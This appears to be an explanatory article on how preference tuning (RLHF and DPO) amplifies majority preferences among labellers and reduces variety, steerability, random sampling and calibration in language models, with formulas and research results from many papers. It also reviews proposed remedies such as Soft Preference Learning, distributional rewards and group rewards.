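A wider pool of labellers brings more disagreement, but a standard reward model gives each answer only one score. Some projects settle the disagreement before training, for instance by majority vote. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment, majority voting did worse than keeping every rating. Even when the dataset contains every labeller's choice, the tuned model can still give the majority's answer almost every time.

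### A population split 60 to 40

Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and 40 per cent prefer B. If d is the reward gap r(A) − r(B), the reward model's average loss on this pair is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives

d = log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41

At this point the reward model still records the split accurately, since 0.41 can be converted back to 60 per cent. The distortion comes from training against the reward. If A and B start out equally likely, the best policy makes A 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as B. At β = 1, the tuned model gives A 60 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, A is 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) times as likely as B, so the model gives it 98 per cent of the time.

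More comparisons from the same population only make this result more certain. With 100 comparisons, the share favouring A usually falls between 50 and 70 per cent, so the best policy could give A anywhere from half the time to nearly always. With 10,000, the share usually falls between 59 and 61 per cent, and the best policy gives A 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

Like the agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors, the reward gap can't show whether labellers are lastingly divided or merely inconsistent.

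### Separating variety from the pull towards the reference model

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers. If a share p of the population prefers answer y to the alternative, the best policy under RLHF or DPO is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, a split of 80% to 20% becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

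Slocum and colleagues argue that the same rule removes ordinary variety. They predict that the tuned model will pick one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if labellers barely care which one a sentence contains. But this depends on β. A split of 52 to 48 becomes 69 to 31 at β = 0.1, and the less popular word almost vanishes only at β = 0.01. Their other example is a hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates. If 60 per cent of preferred answers in training used classical geometry and 40 per cent used coordinates, the tuned model might try coordinates on fewer than 2 per cent of its attempts.

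They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one weight. It equals the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), which is high when π writes text the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy H(π), which is high when π's answers are varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

Here α is the weight on variety. The best policy becomes

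π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) × exp( r(x, y)/α )

When α = β, this is ordinary RLHF. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the 60 to 40 split becomes 88 to 12 at α = 0.2 and stays 60 to 40 at α = 1. The ratio α/β works like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens, so the most probable answers stay the most probable.

A large α flattens the reference distribution, as entropy bonuses generally do, so bad answers become more likely too. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a garbled text that is a million times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model becomes only about four times less likely, unless the reward model gives it a lower score. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1.

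The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on Anthropic's comparisons, and paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs. On six of those pairs, it also beat every sampling rule tested. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the names more varied but produced many non-words.

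They also trained models on a different preference dataset and gave them up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems for which at least one attempt was right.

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Medium, 1 attempt | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
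| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

The extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and a user who asks once would do better with DPO. When the researchers added min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less likely than the top one, Soft Preference Learning still did best on the hard MATH problems, but DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems.

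On 60 political statements, the model trained with α/β = 2 also took more varied positions than the DPO model. Slocum and colleagues did not compare those positions with the views of any real population, so the test does not show whether the model expressed each view in proportion to how many people hold it.

### When the reference model takes sides

So far A and B have started out equally likely, but real answers rarely do. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that an uneven start distorts the result even if the reward is perfect and β is 1. Suppose the reference model gives B nine times as often as A. The 60 to 40 preference for A multiplies its odds by only 1.5, so A ends up with 14 per cent. If the reference model gives B 99 times as often, A ends up with 1.5 per cent. They call the extreme case preference collapse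 and warn that it wipes out minority views, although in this example it wipes out the view of the majority, who prefer A.

A smaller β weakens the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority's share. So unless the reference model is neutral, no value of β reproduces the population's shares in general.

When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. This also limits what the finding means. A long text can be far less probable than a short one even when the view it expresses is common, because the same view can appear in thousands of other wordings.

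Their remedy drops the reference model and adds an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, which is Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. If labellers prefer one answer to another 60 to 40, the model produces the two answers in that same ratio. On its own, this method sometimes produced nonsense, including an answer that repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times. A modified version applies the bonus only to answers that the reference model finds likely enough and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest.

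With Llama 2 7B at β = 1, one setting of the modified version cut the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. The average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity, which is usually lower for fluent text, rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The entropy of the output fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so matching preferences between pairs of answers did not make the output more varied overall. The tuning also aimed to match the reward model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

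### Hidden context and the Borda count

With three or more answers, pooling labels can distort the reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which criterion they applied. They prove that if labellers compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted reward ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

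The reward model's training loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an answer that wins more comparisons overall gets a higher reward, regardless of which answers it beat.

Their proof includes an example with three kinds of labeller:

| Share of labellers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B wins only 40 per cent of the time against A but 90 per cent against C, for an average of 65 per cent. B therefore receives the highest reward, although A is the first choice of 60 per cent of the labellers. Minimising the loss on these figures gives B a reward about 0.15 higher than A's. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the tuned model would output B 81 per cent of the time and A 19 per cent. If the dataset had contained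 only A and B, a model tuned on the same labellers' choices would have output A 98 per cent of the time.

There is a case for B, since no labeller ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus options and smoothing over sharp disagreement. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) objects that the rule is unintuitive and lacks a strong justification from basic principles. The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 35 per cent and A would win.

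A comparison also records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford college.

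More data does not solve this, because the labels record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Suppose half of a population values answer B 3 points above answer A and the other half values it 1 point below, so B is better by 1 point on average. In another population, half value B 1 point above A and half value it 3 points below, so B is worse by 1 point on average. Both populations split 50 to 50, so their labels look identical. The ranking does match average value if disagreement is spread in the same way over all answers, so it is mainly likely to be wrong about answers that divide people more than others do.

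Some theorists think the voting problem is less serious in practice. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each pair. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also mentions such a result and calls the assumption practical. With one label per pair, however, that one person's choice counts as the majority, so the guarantee covers the labels collected and not the wider population. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* also cites a proof that, as the pool of labellers grows, their preferences almost certainly contain a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single reward can represent a cycle, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C.

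### Reward models that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of values for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The chance that a labeller prefers A to B is then

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example above, A wins 60 per cent of the time against both opponents, even though B is far more popular than C. A model of this kind can fit that pattern by giving A a large standard deviation, which marks A as the divisive answer.

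They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. GPT-3.5 relabelled half of the data by the opposite criterion so that the prompt didn't reveal which criterion applied. For the models that predicted a mean and a standard deviation, the share of variation explained by the answers was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The drop showed that something was missing from the data, even though the model had been given no information that there were two criteria.

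A developer can also be cautious by scoring answers by the low end of the range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. For a model that spread its estimate over ten possible values, the figure was 32 per cent using its average estimate, but 13 per cent using the bottom 1 per cent of its range. This model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 for the ordinary model. These tests covered only the reward models, not assistants trained with them. Later work such as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains similar models on datasets with several labels per comparison, which show disagreement more directly.

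### Separate rewards for separate groups

If the dataset records which labeller made each choice, a developer can look for groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward must fit some groups badly, and that the minimum error grows as a group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They instead train several reward models. The program assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own labellers and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains one language model to maximise the score of whichever group is worst off:

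maximise over π: min over groups u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated labellers from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

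The gains in the tuned language model are less clear. On one pair of groups, the max-min model beat the starting model in 57.5 and 60 per cent of comparisons, against 55 and 45 per cent for a single reward trained on the ten-to-one data. But the max-min method seems to have learned from balanced groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal numbers, which scored 56 and 52 per cent. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a single review can be both.

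When groups want opposite things, the max-min rule ignores their sizes. Suppose one group gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other group does the reverse. The worst-off group does best when the model gives each answer half the time, whether the population splits 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. The result also depends on how the two groups' rewards compare, which the labels can't determine because Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero. Adding 0.5 to all of the first group's rewards would fit its labels equally well, but the rule would then have the model give A only a quarter of the time.

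*MPO* (2025) adds that competing objectives make training unstable and that using several reward models makes it expensive. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a guarantee for the whole population need not hold for any group within it, and that solving the problem separately for each group fails when a user belongs to several, as real people do.

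### The case for a single reward

Exaggerating the majority's preference helps when the minority is mistaken. If A is correct and every labeller errs 40 per cent of the time, a model that gives A 98 per cent of the time is much more accurate than its labellers. Slocum and colleagues suspect this is partly why a very large α lowered quality, since labellers disagree on 37 per cent of Anthropic's comparisons and much of that disagreement may be random.

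*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from a small fraction to nearly half. These estimates are hard to check because an honest minority choice can look just like an error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out only logically contradictory labels, and keeps disagreements where labellers agree on which answer is better but not on how good each one is.

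The methods differ in the disagreements they can tell apart:

| Method | What it can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Large and small majorities | Random error, indifference and lasting division |
| Soft Preference Learning and preference matching | The same as a single reward; they change only how strongly the model follows the majority | The same as a single reward |
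| Distributional reward | Answers that divide labellers and answers that don't | Who disagrees, and whether from error or conviction |
| Group rewards with max-min | Labellers with lasting differences in taste, if the data identify them | A group with a legitimate view and a group that shares a mistake |

None of these methods can recognise a non-attitude from a single label, because a labeller with no opinion still picks an answer.

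Some sincere preferences should also have no influence. If 20 per cent of labellers favour an answer that helps someone commit a crime, a proportional model would give that answer a fifth of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that weighting people by the strength of their feelings is also risky because it can give control to those with the most extreme preferences. Choosing which minorities to serve requires a moral judgement, which no loss function can derive from comparisons alone.

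A single default can satisfy more people than a mix of answers. If 60 per cent of users want A, a model that always gives A satisfies 60 per cent of them. A model that gives A 60 per cent of the time, regardless of who is asking, satisfies only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). However, always giving A fails the same 40 per cent every time. A developer who wants a mix of views can set the shares directly, using the stance-distribution matching proposed by Dierking and colleagues, instead of inheriting them from the labels. But a model given each user's preference could satisfy everyone. Dierking and colleagues therefore accept a narrow default as a fallback, provided users can override it. For example, an assistant might usually suggest recipes with meat or dairy, but not to a user known to be vegan.

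## Abilities that weaken after tuning

Users can override a narrow default only if the model can still give another answer when told to. Researchers have measured how tuning affects this ability, as well as random choice, confidence and scores on standard tests.

### Taking another view on request

Steerability is how well a model adopts a stated perspective when told to. Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, to test how steerability changes when training favours one side of a disagreement. Each question offers two reasonable actions from opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions. For example, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, depending on their attitude to uncertainty. Other dimensions contrast hierarchy with equal standing, and personal choice with loyalty to a group.

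For each dimension, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one towards each end, making 12 in total. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini; RLHF on Llama 3.1; and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept about half the questions out of training, including all those about work or family. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each of the two views when instructed to. In a separate recognition test, the model read a description of one view and picked the matching action, and it had to be right for both views.

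| Llama 3.1 on held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained view by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either view when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for either view | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family. With DPO, steerability fell below 25 per cent at β = 0.05 but stayed above 80 per cent at β = 2 (20 and 0.5 in the paper's reciprocal notation). RLHF with a weak KL penalty also made the trained view the default, even when a quarter of the labels favoured the other view, as expected from the arithmetic of majority dominance.

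A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. In most failures, the model also failed the recognition test, so the second cause explained only a small share. Further training on recognition questions alone made the narrowed models steerable again, and in ten of the 12 copies their usual answers hardly changed.

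The recognition score may overstate what the model lost. Random guessing would match both views 25 per cent of the time, so a score of 11 per cent suggests that the model picked the same action whichever view it had read about. It may have learned to choose the trained option in any multiple-choice question. Free-text answers support this reading. An AI judge rated them from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested view. When the models were told to argue for the view that training opposed, their average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so they still argued for it, but about half as strongly.

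A smaller experiment with political survey questions also complicates the link between recognition and steerability, because after one-sided SFT steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 per cent. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so this improvement may partly be transfer between similar tasks.

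In these experiments, all the SFT examples for a dimension favoured the same view, whereas companies train their deployed assistants on many objectives and values at once. The near-total loss in the table therefore shows what one-sided training can do and is not an estimate for any product. Dierking and colleagues also cite some evidence of a loss in released models. *Spectrum Tuning* (2026) found tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

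### Setting the mix of views directly

Restoring steerability leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer decides how often each view should appear. If q is that target and p is the actual mix of views in the model's answers, the objective becomes

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − c · KL(p ‖ q)

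where c is the weight on matching the target. For a single prompt, the best share for each view s is

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, where a = c/(c + β)

and p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. The relative probabilities of different answers expressing the same view stay as RLHF would set them.

In the earlier example, labellers split 60 to 40, and RLHF with β = 0.1 gave the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time. With a target of 50 to 50, the new objective reduces this to 88 per cent at c = 0.1 and to 60 per cent at c = 0.9. If c stays at 0.9 and β shrinks towards zero, the majority's share rises only to 61 per cent, whereas ordinary RLHF would eliminate the other answer.

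One AI judge decides which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another rates the stance of each sampled answer. An answer earns a bonus if its stance is rarer than the target and loses reward if its stance is too common. The researchers tried this in two runs. Each run rewarded one end of one dimension and set a balanced target on another. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded view rose from 43 to 97 per cent, while the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the two goals conflicted.

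The program matches the target across all relevant prompts together, not for each one separately. A model could therefore give the same one-sided answer to a question every time, as long as it took the other side on other questions. The researchers did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

### Choosing at random

Some requests call for a random choice, such as picking a number or simulating a survey respondent. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o target distributions and asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls per target. When the target was 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, GPT-4o answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Across seven targets, a single answer accounted for more than 94 per cent of calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to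 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. For some targets, the top answer scored more than 14 above the runner-up. At temperature T, a gap of 14 makes the top answer exp(14/T) times as likely as the runner-up. A 70 to 30 split would therefore need a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

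Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Across five target distributions, GPT-4o's draws were 0.52 from the target on average, but when it described the distribution in a single call, its description was only 0.03 away. The prompt already contained the target, so the model had little to do but repeat it, which makes the contrast less impressive.

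Their survey experiment is better evidence, since the model had to supply the distribution itself. For 100 opinion questions, they asked GPT-4o to answer as each of 100 Americans with specified demographic traits. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 relative to the real survey results. When they asked directly for the distribution of opinion, the error was 0.22. Verbalized sampling is based on this idea of asking for a distribution. For simulations that need a separate answer from each person, they varied the order of the options, the wording and the position of the description, which reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

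Tuning made sampling worse in all three model families tested. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, it rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. More training alone does not cause the problem, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code sampled about as well as the original.

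The word "cannot" in the paper's title slightly overstates the finding. The tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of a 70 to 30 target, closer than its base model did. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on both uneven targets with five options.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. They had the Llama 3.1 base model and four tuned versions play rock paper scissors and hide and seek against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

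| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | +71 |
| Base model | −15 | +51 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21 | +6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50 | −38 |

In four small poetry contests between a base model and two tuned models, human judges always found a base-model poem the most original and a tuned model's poem the most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences followed pleasantness more than originality, which may be why training on preferences produces pleasant poems.

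Newer models still struggle to choose at random. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to pick randomly between equivalent options. In some cases, a model picked one option up to 97 per cent of the time, when an even spread would be 25 per cent. On an evenness scale from 0 to 1, scores for English text ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. The test was run with the models' reasoning switched off and included no base models, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from tuning. An assistant that can run code can use a random number generator to pick numbers, but that doesn't make its poems more varied.

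### Knowing how sure to be

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. If a model were 90 per cent confident in every answer but right 70 per cent of the time, its ECE would be 0.2.

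In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training had made its calibration much worse. Later studies found the same pattern in open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Tuning raised average accuracy from 68 to 72 per cent, but it also raised average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template raised accuracy to 73 per cent and ECE to 0.22, so most of the increase in ECE came from the changed weights. The loss of calibration varied widely between models. With the template, ECE was 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

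The loss matters most when a model is nearly certain and wrong, because a system that refers only doubtful answers to a person will miss these errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95 per cent. Base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and tuned models gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Without the chat template, the increase in three pairs was still 4 to 14 times.

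Those multiples partly reflect a general rise in confidence, since tuned models also gave more correct answers at this confidence level. A fairer measure is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong. By the paper's counts, this share was 3 to 4 per cent for the base models, about the error rate expected at 95 per cent confidence, and 10 to 26 per cent for the tuned models.

Loss of variety makes a tuned model's confident errors harder to catch. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently got wrong, and 68 per cent of the errors were identical in the new samples. A program that detects errors by looking for disagreement between samples would miss them.

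Overconfidence comes partly from reward models, which prefer flat statements to hedged ones, and partly from benchmarks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, just like a wrong answer, so optimising for benchmark scores encourages guessing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also increases overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), models had expected calibration errors above 0.3 even before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the training made them more overconfident.

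Researchers have tried to improve calibration both in use and in training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as the model's own instead of the user's. The difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. But they asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence would improve the score. The benefit may be smaller for the answers a model actually gives, most of which are right.

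Huang and colleagues changed the DPO loss to limit how far training can widen the gap between the top answer and the alternatives. In long training runs on Mistral 7B, this removed up to 850 (35 per cent) of the confident errors that ordinary DPO produced, leaving roughly 1,560, compared with 97 for the base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) instead blended the weights of a base model and its tuned version. Some blends kept high accuracy and recovered part of the lost calibration.

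### Scores on standard tests

The InstructGPT project popularised the term "alignment tax" for a fall in performance on standard tests after tuning. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made the model worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension tasks, at choosing the sensible ending of a passage and at translating French into English. They reduced the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, with a weight γ:

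maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[ log π(pretraining text) ]

The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. It worked better than a stronger KL penalty and did not reduce labellers' preference for the model, but some scores remained below GPT-3's.

Whether recent models still pay this tax depends on how one measures it. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the fall in the average score over a set of benchmarks. An average can hide losses. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly both before and after tuning, it may still have lost 15 per cent of the answers and gained a different 15 per cent. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that a model got right before training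 and wrong afterwards. They also subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses:

expected share = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. With four options, 3 of the 15 percentage points in the example would be luck.

They applied this to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall. The largest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics clearly improved. Larger models forgot less. Training base models to reason improved mathematics and logic more, usually with little forgetting except on culture. Blending the weights of models, which had helped calibration, did not reliably prevent forgetting.

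All six models in the MMLU comparison became more accurate with tuning, but in all five pairs in Huang and colleagues' test, the tuned model was less accurate, by 8 to 11 percentage points. That test gave no answer options, and many of its questions were about obscure people and things. Tuning may therefore mainly weaken the recall of rare facts.

Some studies report heavier losses. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), one study found that repeated fine-tuning damaged knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that the damage grew with model size between one and seven billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues found a different trend, probably because they studied widely used training recipes rather than a series of separate fine-tuning tasks. The survey also describes evidence that some apparent forgetting can be reversed, because the model still has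 the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Harmon and colleagues likewise note that a model may get a question wrong after tuning without having lost the fact.

None of these comparisons covers the leading commercial models of 2026. Their developers don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't test the same model before and after tuning.

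## Similar answers across models and in people's writing

A model can often repeat the same answer without its answers resembling those of other models. Suppose two companies each train an assistant that gives one particular name 92 per cent of the time when asked to name a cat. If that name is Luna for both assistants, their answers will match about 84 per cent of the time. If it is Luna for one and Milo for the other, their answers will match only about 4 per cent of the time.

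Narrowing within each model therefore makes models more alike only if they settle on the same answers. It is reasonable to expect this, because companies pretrain on much of the same web text, often train on answers from the same few teacher models, and collect comparisons from people who tend to prefer familiar text.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. They collected about 26,000 such requests from WildChat, such as asking for a joke about electric vehicles or a new smartwatch feature for older people. For a test set of 100 requests, they sampled 50 answers from each model and compared them using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

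When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models; all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own way of answering. In the paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

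The researchers then tested whether automatic scores track people's opinions when several answers are about equally good. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. Six reward models and four AI judges scored the same answers. The researchers also scored each answer by how predictable it was to each of 56 language models. All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less well among answers of similar quality than over the full set. The scores also matched less well on answers that divided the raters.

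Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect reward model, because when answers barely differ in quality, more of the variation in their average ratings comes from chance, which no model can predict. The finding still matters for training, since optimisation can turn a small reward error into a strong preference for one of two equally liked answers. The correlations don't show how large such errors usually are.

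Jiang and colleagues did not test base models, and they leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining, from tuning or from something else.

### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They used the original answers from 43 of the models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, and new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

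The answers about time did not form two clusters. In the original answers, 90.2 per cent used the river, 3.3 per cent used weaving, and the other images formed a long tail that included the thief, at 4.5 per cent. In the new answers, 80.5 per cent used the river. One dominant image with many rare ones shows little variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it doesn't represent the others well.

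Their second objection is that almost any two sensible answers to one request will be more alike than answers to unrelated requests, because they share a topic, a language and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, depending on whether an AI model or a clustering program sorted the ideas. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, the share was 28 to 44 per cent.

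A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers make the same point. The remaining gap is real, but any group of writers, including people, would produce some gap because writers sometimes have the same idea. The stricter baseline may also hide some sameness, because it consists of models' answers. If all models write about a topic in one style, that style makes different ideas look alike, and the added similarity becomes part of the baseline.

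The finding about eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models were completely interchangeable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of the 25, so a count of eight puts them somewhere between completely interchangeable and completely distinct. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot set of human answers to three prompts, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

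A model asked the same open question repeatedly often returns to one idea, and different models often share it. That much of the original claim still stands, including for newer models. Across the 15 that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the average similarity between answers from the same model was still 0.805. Neither paper establishes that models' answers are more alike than people's would be, and people might also choose the river, which is a very old human metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion that only changes in training can help, since rewording the request raised the measured variety.

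### Whether tuning brings models together

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families with different base models, stage by stage to see whether tuning makes them more alike. After SFT, their answers kept becoming more similar in meaning during preference optimisation. Differences in form, such as layout and characteristic vocabulary, grew in some respects and shrank in others.

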